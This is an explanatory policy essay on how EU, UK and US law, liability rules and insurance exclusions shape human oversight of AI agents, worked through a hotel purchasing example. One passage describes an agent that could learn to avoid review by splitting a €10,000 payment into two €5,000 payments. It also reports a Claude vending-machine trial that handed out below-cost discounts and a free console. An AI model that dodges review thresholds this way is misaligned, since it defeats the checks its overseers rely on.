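CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations responsible for the standards, are drafting under time pressure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. The law firm CMS reports that these include fewer stages before publication and a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts, and that several committee members warned of damage to consensus. A hurried choice by a small group could last for years, although a committee can revise a standard without a vote in parliament.

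CEN-CENELEC adopted the first of the standards, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The oversight standard is still a draft, and DIN set 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry on it. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. A provider that builds to the Spanish guideline now may have to rebuild if the European standard differs.

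### The 2026 Omnibus

Article 14 was due to apply to the Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

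The compliance deadline is now 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the standards and national authorities were late and compliance had become more costly than expected.

The episode shows that legislators can loosen an oversight mandate quickly. The Omnibus became law eight months after it was proposed. Besides changing dates, it narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software meant solely for convenience or efficiency does not count as having a safety function. It also weakened the duty to train staff. Companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where Article 14 and neighbouring requirements may be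 limited for products such as medical devices, if other EU law protects people equally well. The Commission will do this through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

However, the amendments did not change what Article 14 requires. Legislators postponed it because the supporting documents and institutions were missing, and nobody had to show that agents work better without supervision. No company had yet been subject to the requirement, so it had hardly any of the defenders that, in Pierson's account, make a policy hard to remove.

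The delay also gives autonomous workflows time to spread. Hiring is one of the Annex III areas, so a company can run its recruitment agent for another 16 months without meeting Article 14. Some agents will be exempt for longer, because a provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the new deadline may keep selling that model without the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The original Act already contained this grace period, but the Omnibus moved the cut-off date and clarified that the grace period covers later units of the same model.

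Suppose that in November 2027 a provider launches a recruitment agent that sends rejections and has no override function. It could still be selling the same agent to private companies in 2032. But adding an approval screen in 2029 might count as a significant change of design, and the provider would then have to meet every high-risk requirement. In that case, the grace period would discourage the provider from adding human supervision.

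Few agents will keep the same design for five years, though, because providers often replace the underlying models. Much depends on whether a new model counts as a significant change. Nannini and colleagues describe a related uncertainty about when drift in an agent's behaviour during use might amount to a "substantial modification" of the system. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of any such change.

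The delay probably matters more for lock-in than the precedent does, because it affects what companies build in 2026 and 2027, while the precedent concerns a rule that had not yet begun to apply. The delay's effect could still be small, because few organisations in the Tata survey let agents decide widely without human sign-off, and most of the spread of such autonomy would have to happen in little more than a year.

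### Automated decisions about people

The recruitment agent already faces a stricter rule than Article 14. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application can have such an effect. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

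A company can stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having a recruiter make the decision. European data protection authorities do not accept a token gesture as human involvement, so the recruiter has to consider the application and be able to depart from the software's recommendation. In hiring, data protection law therefore pushes companies towards keeping a human in the loop more than the AI Act does.

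In 1978 France restricted decisions based only on automated processing, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a forerunner of Article 22. The rule has lasted nearly fifty years, but that does not by itself amount to lock-in, and its reach has changed without any amendment. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

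Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British organisations have been able to make significant decisions by automated means alone on most legal grounds. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it and contest it, but they have to provide human intervention only afterwards, and only if the person asks for it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

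This is better evidence than the Omnibus that mandates can be relaxed, since British companies had worked under the old rule for years before Parliament loosened it. The next change may not need an Act, because ministers can define meaningful human involvement by regulation. Companies may be slower to change than the law. A recruiter with applicants in both London and Paris still has to satisfy Article 22 for the Paris applicants, and may find one supervised process cheaper than two separate ones.

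The Commission has proposed a smaller relaxation for the EU. Its November 2025 text would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. This proposal was separate from the one on the AI Act, and the regulation adopted in July 2026 did not change Article 22.

California has moved towards requiring human supervision. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, objecting that its restrictions were too broad. In September 2026 the state adopted a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone.

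Britain and California moved in opposite directions in response to the same generation of technology, so their choices probably owe more to politics and the kind of decision involved than to any finding about how well agents perform. Human review also takes less time overall for dismissals than for job applications, because even a large employer dismisses far fewer people than it rejects as applicants, and a manager can look at each case. If agents one day judged dismissals better than managers do, California's rule would keep companies from leaving those decisions to them, but repealing it would save companies little time.

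### The American exemption for clinical software

A law can favour human supervision without requiring it, by making supervised products cheaper to sell, as American medical device law does. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and must not analyse medical images or signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

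A company can sell software that recommends an antibiotic without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the software displays the laboratory values and treatment guidelines behind the recommendation and meets the other conditions for exemption. If the software ordered the drug itself, a doctor would have no recommendation to review, and the company would have to treat the software as a medical device. The company could then spend months preparing evidence for the FDA. A start-up with little money therefore has good reason to build the version that only recommends, even if it believes the other would get patients treated sooner.

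This incentive makes sense as long as doctors catch the software's errors. If the autonomous version became safer, the exemption would still steer investment towards the supervised one, and hospitals would organise their work around doctors reviewing its recommendations. Autonomous software is harder to bring to market but not banned, so a company that can prove its product safe may still sell it.

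The exemption is in a statute, but much of its practical meaning comes from FDA guidance, which the agency can revise by itself. The FDA's 2022 guidance excluded software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, and software for time-critical decisions, where a doctor has little opportunity to consider anything else. Congress did not change the statute, but the FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that it meets the other conditions. The software must still address its recommendation to a professional who can check it.

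### Agents that act faster than people can review

Some agents may act too fast for a person to oversee them as they work. If an agent takes ten actions a second and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one, approving every action would take 300 reviewers working at once. If a supervisor instead watches the agent and needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the agent will take another 300 actions in that time. A law that required real-time oversight of such an agent would in effect ban it, or would lead reviewers to approve actions without looking at them.

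One reply is that people need to review only irreversible actions. An agent can draft, sort and calculate without review, but wait for a person's approval before it sends money abroad or deletes a customer's records. If one action in a thousand is irreversible, the agent above produces 36 such actions an hour, which one person could review in 18 minutes at 30 seconds each.

This works only if somebody can tell in advance which actions are irreversible. A company can withdraw a rejection email the next day, but by then the applicant may have accepted another job. A bank may be able to recall a transfer in the first hour but not in the second.

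Small reversible actions can also add up to a large loss. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and after a month the business had lost money. When a later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it gave away a PlayStation 5. A rule about irreversible actions might have stopped Claude from giving away the console, but probably not from giving the discounts, because each was too small to send to a reviewer. Preventing losses from small discounts requires a spending limit or a daily check of the accounts.

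An agent might also learn to avoid review. Nannini and colleagues list this risk among the difficulties of supervising agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. An agent rewarded for paying invoices quickly could discover that two payments of €5,000 go through when one of €10,000 has to wait for approval. When discussing cybersecurity, they say limits on an agent's privileges should sit outside the model that generates its actions. For payments, this could mean that the bank enforces a limit on the total sent to each supplier.

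Article 14 leaves room for selective review because it ties oversight to risk and context. The draft standard seems to do the same through its clause on situations where real-time intervention is infeasible. Article 22 of the GDPR instead considers how significantly a decision affects the person concerned, though this often covers the same cases. The two-person check on biometric matches is less adaptable because it applies to every match a deployer wants to act on.

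### Who can change each rule

Only some of these changes need a legislative vote. A committee, a minister or an agency can make the others, usually faster and with less public attention.

| Rule | Date | What it fixes | How it can be changed | Has it been changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | In force 2024; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to monitor, override and stop high-risk systems | EU legislation; the Commission can limit it for some products | Postponed in 2026, wording unchanged |
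| AI Act, two-person biometric check | In force 2024; applies from December 2027 | Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it | EU legislation; EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum uses | Postponed in 2026, wording unchanged |
| AI Act, Article 26 | In force 2024; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployers must assign competent overseers and suspend dangerous systems | EU legislation | Postponed in 2026 |
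| Oversight standard prEN 18229-3 | Draft of August 2026 | Detailed functions, tests and documentation | Revision by the standards committee | Still a draft |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies since May 2018 | Limits on significant decisions that are solely automated | EU legislation; court rulings alter its reach | Wider reading by the court in 2023; relaxation proposed in November 2025 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | 2025; in effect since February 2026 | Human intervention on request after most automated decisions | Act of Parliament; ministerial regulations on some definitions | Itself a relaxation of Article 22 |
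| California's ban on AI-only firing | September 2026 | A person must take part in a decision to dismiss | State legislation | New; a broader bill failed in 2025 |
| US clinical software exemption | 2016 | Lighter regulation if a clinician can review the basis of the advice | Act of Congress; FDA guidance on its interpretation | Guidance relaxed in January 2026 |

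## Liability rules: who pays when a human approved and when no one did

The AI Act does not require anyone to approve an ordinary purchase, so most companies can decide whether a person checks what their agents order. That decision depends partly on who pays when an order goes wrong.

Suppose a hotel tells its AI purchasing agent to buy ten travel cots strong enough for a toddler, but the agent orders 100 cots made for newborns, at $300 each. The supplier delivers them and refuses to take them back, so the hotel loses $30,000. A month later, one of the cots collapses under a two-year-old. She breaks her arm, and her family claims $200,000. The cots aren't defective, and would have held a newborn. The hotel is the deployer, and the software company that sold it the agent is the provider. Who pays may depend on whether a purchasing clerk clicked "approve" before the order went out.

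### The hotel's contract with the supplier

In most of the United States, the hotel owes the supplier $30,000 whether or not the clerk saw the order. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), a model law for the states, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An electronic agent is any program that acts without a person's review. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, argues that this probably includes AI agents and concludes that whoever used the agent is responsible by default.

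An approval can even hurt the hotel by making a mistaken order harder to cancel. A buyer can sometimes cancel if the seller had reason to know the order was a mistake, and a supplier might well wonder why a hotel with 20 rooms wants 100 cots. But if the clerk confirmed the quantity, the supplier can reply that it took her word for it. Accepting a deal afterwards, which is called ratification, can have the same effect. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) suggests that ratification could bind companies to contracts their AI agents negotiated. A clerk who signs for the cots and puts them in storage may have ratified the order without meaning to.

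Private customers have more protection. Under section 10 of UETA, a person who makes an error when dealing with a company's electronic agent can undo the transaction if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. Companies cannot remove this right by contract, so an online shop has good reason to show a confirmation screen before every purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also applies the section to shoppers whose own agents buy the wrong thing. That reading is doubtful, because the section covers only errors that the individual makes, but a cautious provider will still keep the confirmation prompt.

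Section 14 is an early rule that favours autonomous operation. In 1999 the typical electronic agent was a program that reordered stock when a warehouse ran low. Without the rule, a supplier might have refused any order that no person had signed, fearing the buyer would later disown it. By December 2000, 23 states had adopted the Act (Gabriel, 2000). Today 49 have it, although Illinois joined only in 2021. New York has its own statute, and the federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts that electronic agents make. In March 2026 the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* still used section 14's original wording.

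Section 14 has lasted twenty-seven years, but that does not amount to lock-in, because nobody has shown that a different rule would be better. Section 14 also leaves companies free to supervise their agents. For example, the hotel and its supplier can agree that any order above $5,000 needs a named person's confirmation. The hotel has a strong reason to limit its agent because it has to pay for whatever the agent orders. If it could disown orders that nobody had reviewed, it could run the agent carelessly and cancel the bad purchases, at least until suppliers stopped dealing with agents.

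### The hotel's contract with the software company

The hotel will want the software company to cover the $30,000, but their contract probably rules most of that out. Proskauer found that the terms for early agent products disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and required users to cover the company's costs if somebody sued over their use. JPMorgan has the client bear losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

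Business software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the hotel pays $1,000 a month, it can recover at most $12,000, even when the software company is clearly in breach, and bears the other $18,000. If the agent had ordered 1,000 cots for $300,000, the cap would still be $12,000. The cap depends on the price of the software, which may have little to do with how much the agent can spend.

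The clerk is worth her wages to the hotel only if the agent errs often enough. Suppose the hotel places 2,000 orders a year, one in 1,000 is bad, and each bad order costs $30,000. The clerk spends three minutes on each order, or 100 hours a year, which costs about $3,000. If she catches half of the bad orders, she prevents $30,000 in losses a year. With a better agent that makes one bad order in 100,000, she prevents only $300 in losses and still costs $3,000. A hotel that counted only these losses would stop having her approve orders.

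The software company has different incentives, since it doesn't pay the clerk and an approval prompt costs it almost nothing. If the contract makes the customer responsible for every action it confirms, the prompt also protects the company from claims. So the company may keep the prompt after the clerk has stopped being useful to the hotel. Competition limits this, since a rival can offer an agent that requires approval less often. Proskauer expects that as customers demand speed, approvals "could start to wither away".

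In Burnat and Davidson's model, a low cap would lead the hotel to monitor its agent less. But a low cap also gives the hotel more reason to stop bad orders before it has to pay for them.

### Negligence and the injured child

The family has no contract with the software company, and its claim against the hotel will probably rest on negligence. The family must show that the hotel failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula: a precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L.

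At $30 an hour, the clerk's three minutes cost $1.50 per order. Suppose one unchecked order in 50,000 leads to an injury costing $200,000, an expected loss of $4 per order. If the clerk catches half of the dangerous orders, she prevents $2 of expected harm for $1.50, so a hotel that leaves her out is careless. If a better agent halves the risk, she prevents only $1 of expected harm for the same $1.50, and leaving her out is no longer careless. A negligence rule applied this way adjusts to better agents without being amended.

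Courts seldom have such numbers, and they often look at what other companies do. If nearly every hotel has a clerk approve orders, a hotel without one looks careless. The National Law Review predicts that the governance measures of careful companies "could become the standard of care". Hotels would then keep approvers partly because other hotels did, which adds to the gain from matching in the earlier worked example. But courts can demand more than the custom. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Hand found tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although most of the industry had none. Courts can also accept less than the custom if a company has good evidence that its agent is safe.

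A clerk who reviews orders carefully helps the hotel, because she may prevent the injury and her work is evidence that the hotel took care. But if she approves orders without reading them, she can weaken the hotel's defense. The log may record that she approved the cots after two seconds, and the hotel, as her employer, is liable for her carelessness. If there was no clerk, the family has to show that letting the agent buy cots unattended was itself careless, which may take expert evidence on how often such agents fail. A hotel with tested spending limits and an automatic check on age ratings might therefore be less likely to be held liable than one whose clerk does not read what she approves.

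Unsupervised agents carry an extra risk because they can repeat the same error across thousands or even millions of transactions, and Consumer Finance Monitor expects class actions as a result. A company could reduce this risk by checking a sample of orders every day, without having anyone approve each one.

### AB 316 and Moffatt v. Air Canada

The hotel cannot defend itself by blaming the agent. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

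It probably changed few outcomes. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had won with this argument. Its example of a failed attempt was a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The tribunal said it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

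*Moffatt*, a small-claims decision about a chatbot that gave wrong information, does not bind other courts. Rulings on agents that place orders are harder to find. The Fashion Law's *Agentic AI Is Reshaping Commerce. Is the Law Ready?* says existing law can divide responsibility, though speed and scale strain it. Bridget McCormack, who heads the arbitration body AAA-ICDR, and the law professor David Hoffman are less confident. Their paper, which AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* introduces, treats basic questions as unsettled, including what an agent agreed to and on whose authority.

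AB 316 does not make the hotel pay automatically. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier version could exclude evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text expressly allows all three, which leaves autonomous operation some advantage. AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee (analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 316*, 2025). A hotel without a clerk can still argue that nobody could have expected the agent to choose a newborn's cot, but that argument is much weaker if an employee had the order on her screen.

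The software company, too, can still blame the hotel's clerk. Suppose a court would assign the company 60% of the fault if nobody had reviewed the order, but 30% if the clerk had approved it. Where each defendant pays only its own share, her approval would cut the company's bill from $120,000 to $60,000 and raise the hotel's by $60,000.

The proposed federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would go much further for some products. It would protect developers from civil suits over their AI's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. Developers would have to publish technical documentation, and the protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. A purchasing clerk is not a learned professional, so the bill would not change the hotel's case. But a company whose AI designs roof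 beams would have a strong reason to sell it to engineers, who would carry the liability, rather than directly to builders. That incentive would favour human supervision even if the engineers had stopped finding errors.

### Strict product liability

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including cloud services, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. If the accident happened in the EU, the family would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect injured the child. Courts can order the provider to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

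The hotel could not use the Directive to recover its $30,000. Only natural persons can claim, and according to a European Parliament summary, compensation is limited to death or injury, damage to property and the loss of private data.

The clerk's approval would not reduce what the software company owes the family, because under the Directive a third party's contribution to an accident does not lower the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The cap in the hotel's contract doesn't limit the family's claim either. Approval therefore saves the company money mainly by preventing injuries, and if clerks approve everything unread, the company would gain more from an automatic check on age ratings. This makes strict liability less likely than the other rules to preserve an approver who no longer helps. It could still do so if courts decide that people are entitled to expect a human check.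 A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so an agent without a human check may then count as defective for that reason alone.

Most deployers are not manufacturers, but a company can become one by selling a product under its own brand, or by substantially modifying a product and putting it back on the market (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). A hotel chain that licensed the agent to its franchisees under its own name would be strictly liable too.

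| Rule | What an approval does for the hotel | What it does for the software company |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the supplier | Dearer if the hotel wants to plead a mistake; otherwise no effect | No effect |
| Contract with the software company | Cheaper if the clerk catches errors; dearer if the hotel must answer for all it confirms | Cheaper |
| Negligence | Cheaper if the clerk reviews carefully, dearer if she does not | Cheaper, because some of the fault moves to the hotel |
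| EU strict liability | Little effect unless the hotel counts as a manufacturer | Cheaper only if it makes the product safer |
| RISE Act (proposed) | No effect, but dearer for professionals who use AI | Cheaper if the user is a learned professional |

### Europe's withdrawn directive on fault

In the EU, the family's claim against the hotel itself would still depend on national law, which usually requires fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier to prove. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that a deployer's failure to monitor a high-risk system as the instructions required led to the harmful output. The preamble excluded cases where the AI only gave advice and a person then made the decision, because causation in those cases is no harder to prove than usual. The proposal would thus have made unsupervised decisions riskier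 for deployers than supervised ones.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In October 2026, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for new rules in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). About a week later, Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

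Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree that Italy adopted on its own. Since 30 September 2026, it has let courts presume causation and let victims sue a company's liability insurer directly. The decree also makes it a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of a high-risk system if the omission endangers life or safety. An executive who could go to prison will hesitate to remove overseers, even if removing them would save a lot of money. However, the AI Act's oversight duty does not apply until December 2027, so prosecutors may have few cases before then.

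### An approver who absorbs the blame

A company might also keep an approver so that there is someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, because the nearest human operator takes the blame for events over which she had little control. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had seldom practised. The legal scholar Melanie Fink calls a human overseer who takes on responsibility in this way a "liability sponge".

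The clerk fits the description if she has to approve 400 orders a day and spends a few seconds on each. After the accident, the hotel manager and the software company can both say that she approved the cots. If being able to say so matters enough to them, her job could continue even when it adds nothing to safety.

But employers are usually liable for what their employees do at work. The hotel owes the family the same $200,000 whether the careless person was the clerk or the manager who installed the agent. It could in theory try to recover the money from the clerk, but she probably couldn't pay. She therefore gives the hotel almost no financial protection, and it pays her wages every month.

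Her approval gives much more protection to the software company, which does not employ her and can use the approval to shift fault or contractual responsibility to the hotel. An outside professional with separate insurance can also protect the company that hires them, because employers' liability often does not extend to independent contractors. So liability is most likely to preserve a nominal approver where those who benefit from the job do not pay for it.

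Blame can also lead to criminal charges. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A firm that cares more about prosecution or its reputation than about damages could see some value in paying damages while an employee takes the criminal blame, though the case does not show that Uber employed the driver for this purpose.

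Having no human approver can instead spread responsibility across several parties. The National Law Review warns that this happens when a developer, an evaluator and a customer each control part of a system. If each can plausibly blame the others, a victim may give up, and all three would have a reason to oppose a law that made one of them liable for every order.

### How quickly courts and legislatures could reverse these rules

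Liability caps are the easiest to change, because customers can renegotiate them at the next renewal and need only the vendor's agreement. Proskauer notes that the large AI companies began protecting customers against certain copyright claims in 2023, and thinks competition could produce similar terms for agents. Courts can also refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. But a small hotel has little bargaining power, and the advantages of standard clauses that Kahan and Klausner describe also apply to caps.

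California looks unlikely to repeal AB 316, since the Assembly's final vote for it was 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). A repeal could happen within a year, as the bill took less than nine months from its introduction on 24 January 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025) to its enactment on 13 October. But repeal would do little for autonomous operation, because the defence the bill bars had never succeeded.

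Judges can change how negligence law treats autonomous agents without new legislation. The first judge to hear a case on the point can accept the use of a well-tested agent without a human approver. But most claims settle, and it may take many years before enough appeal courts have ruled for a cautious lawyer to tell clients that they can stop approving orders. Until then, the lack of a ruling mostly favors the existing practice.

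Product liability in the EU changes slowly. The previous directive dates from 1985. The Commission proposed its replacement in 2022, the EU adopted it in October 2024, and member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law. Germany published its new act on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), while Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Spain as at an early stage. The old rules will apply to older products for about another ten years. Britain is further behind, and its Law Commission is consulting until January 2027. Reversing a liability rule could take as long, but a rule that rewards fewer injuries, whether or not a human supervises the AI, is less likely to need reversing.

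Section 14 of UETA would be the hardest to replace. A revised uniform act needs the votes of at least 20 states at the Uniform Law Commission, and then each legislature has to adopt it. The Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) lists no committee on electronic agents. A single state could try to require human review, but its statute would probably conflict with the E-SIGN Act, which bars invalidating a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved. Congress could amend that act, but companies that want human review can already require it in their own contracts.

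The RISE Act would be easier to stop now than to repeal later. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, the bill lapses and a member must reintroduce it. Once in force, it would give developers a valuable protection to defend, much as Civil War pensions gave veterans a reason to organise in Pierson's example. The professionals who carried the liability would have a reason to seek repeal, and some of them, such as doctors and lawyers, are already well organised.

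## Insurance policies and filings: what coverage depends on

A general liability policy covers injuries to other people, so the hotel's insurer would ordinarily pay the $200,000 to the injured child's family. The insurer would not reimburse the $30,000 for the unwanted cots, which is an ordinary business loss.

The insurer pays for the injury, so it has a reason to care how the hotel orders cots, and it can influence this in four ways. It can add an exclusion, which removes a named kind of loss from the policy. It can set a sub-limit, such as $50,000 for a loss involving AI under a policy that otherwise pays up to $1 million. It can charge a higher premium if nobody supervises the agent. It can also make cover conditional on something the hotel does, such as having a clerk approve every order.

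Suppose, as before, that the hotel places 2,000 orders a year and that one unchecked order in 50,000 leads to a $200,000 injury. Leaving aside the money lost on wrong orders, the insurer expects to pay $8,000 a year. A clerk who catches half of the dangerous orders saves the insurer $4,000 a year and costs the hotel $3,000 in wages. If the insurer takes $4,000 off the premium because the hotel employs her, the hotel will keep her.

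If a better agent then halves the risk, the clerk saves the insurer only $2,000. If the insurer knew this, it would cut the discount to $2,000, and the hotel would stop having her approve orders. Otherwise, it might go on offering $4,000 for years, and the hotel would keep an approver who costs more than the injuries she prevents. An insurer could just as easily make the opposite mistake and charge the same premium with or without a clerk. The hotel would then save $3,000 by dropping her, even if she still prevented $4,000 worth of injuries.

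### The ISO exclusions and the filings that followed

Many American insurers take their standard clauses from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO drafts a clause once and files it in many states, and insurers can then adopt it instead of writing their own. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) described such a multistate filing for ISO's generative AI exclusions, which took effect in January 2026.

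The broadest exclusion removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising out of generative AI. A narrower one removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

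Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes ISO's full definition of generative AI, which covers a trained system with the "ability to create content or responses". A purchasing agent that writes its own orders probably fits. The definition doesn't mention human review, so under the broadest version of the exclusion, the hotel could lose its cover for the child's injury whether or not the clerk had approved the cots. The hotel might argue that her carelessness caused the injury, but the insurer only needs to show that the claim arose out of AI. A building contractor who used AI for a single estimate could also lose cover if that estimate contributed to a later claim.

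Such an exclusion penalises supervised and autonomous agents alike, and favours hotels where a clerk orders by hand. It is also unlikely to cause lock-in. A hotel without cover bears the $8,000 itself, so it gains from keeping a clerk to supervise the agent only while the losses she prevents exceed what she costs. A small hotel might still keep her, or give up the agent, if a single $200,000 claim would bankrupt it.

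Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Minnesota was the only state with no records. Of the total, 2,369 were in force. These figures do not show how many customers have lost cover, because one insurer can account for dozens of records and a filing in force only permits the insurer to use the clause.

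More than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions, mostly with ISO's wording, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The paper cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Some insurers may only want the option of excluding AI. AIG, for example, filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. In July, a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

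According to CSIS, ISO confirmed on 10 July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, although the same paper elsewhere describes Verisk as only weighing them. There seems to have been no public news of the draft since. The draft's definition of an agentic system could matter more for supervision than anything in the existing forms. If ISO defined it as a system that acts without a person's approval, a hotel where a clerk approves the system's actions would keep its cover, and a hotel without a clerk would lose it. If the definition included every system that acts through software tools, both hotels would lose their cover.

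For an agent that pays invoices, the existing ISO exclusions change little, because general liability policies do not normally cover money sent to the wrong account. Companies use crime, cyber or professional liability insurance for that. Some exclusions in professional lines are broader than ISO's. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer W.R. Berkley has one for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and that Hamilton Select has a similar one for generative AI in its professional liability policies. A defendant could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI played a part, even if a person had carefully checked the work.

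### Silent coverage of agents

Most insurers have not yet addressed AI agents in their policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be silent coverage, which is coverage under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write its report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

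AIUC has an interest in the result because it sells the alternative. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to push new products.

A table by the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight lines of corporate insurance, and CSIS counts 90 of its 112 cells as excluded. This count need not contradict the AIUC estimate, because the table weights every combination equally, regardless of the money involved, while AIUC estimated a share of total exposure. The table also dates from October 2025 and still shows injury claims as covered by general liability policies, although ISO's broadest form removes that cover.

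Silent coverage favours autonomous operation if the insurer does not ask about agents. The hotel can then drop the clerk, save her wages and pay the same premium. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker quoted by CSIS, wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". The hotel still runs some risk, because a court may have to decide whether the old wording covers an agent.

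### Does any cover depend on human review?

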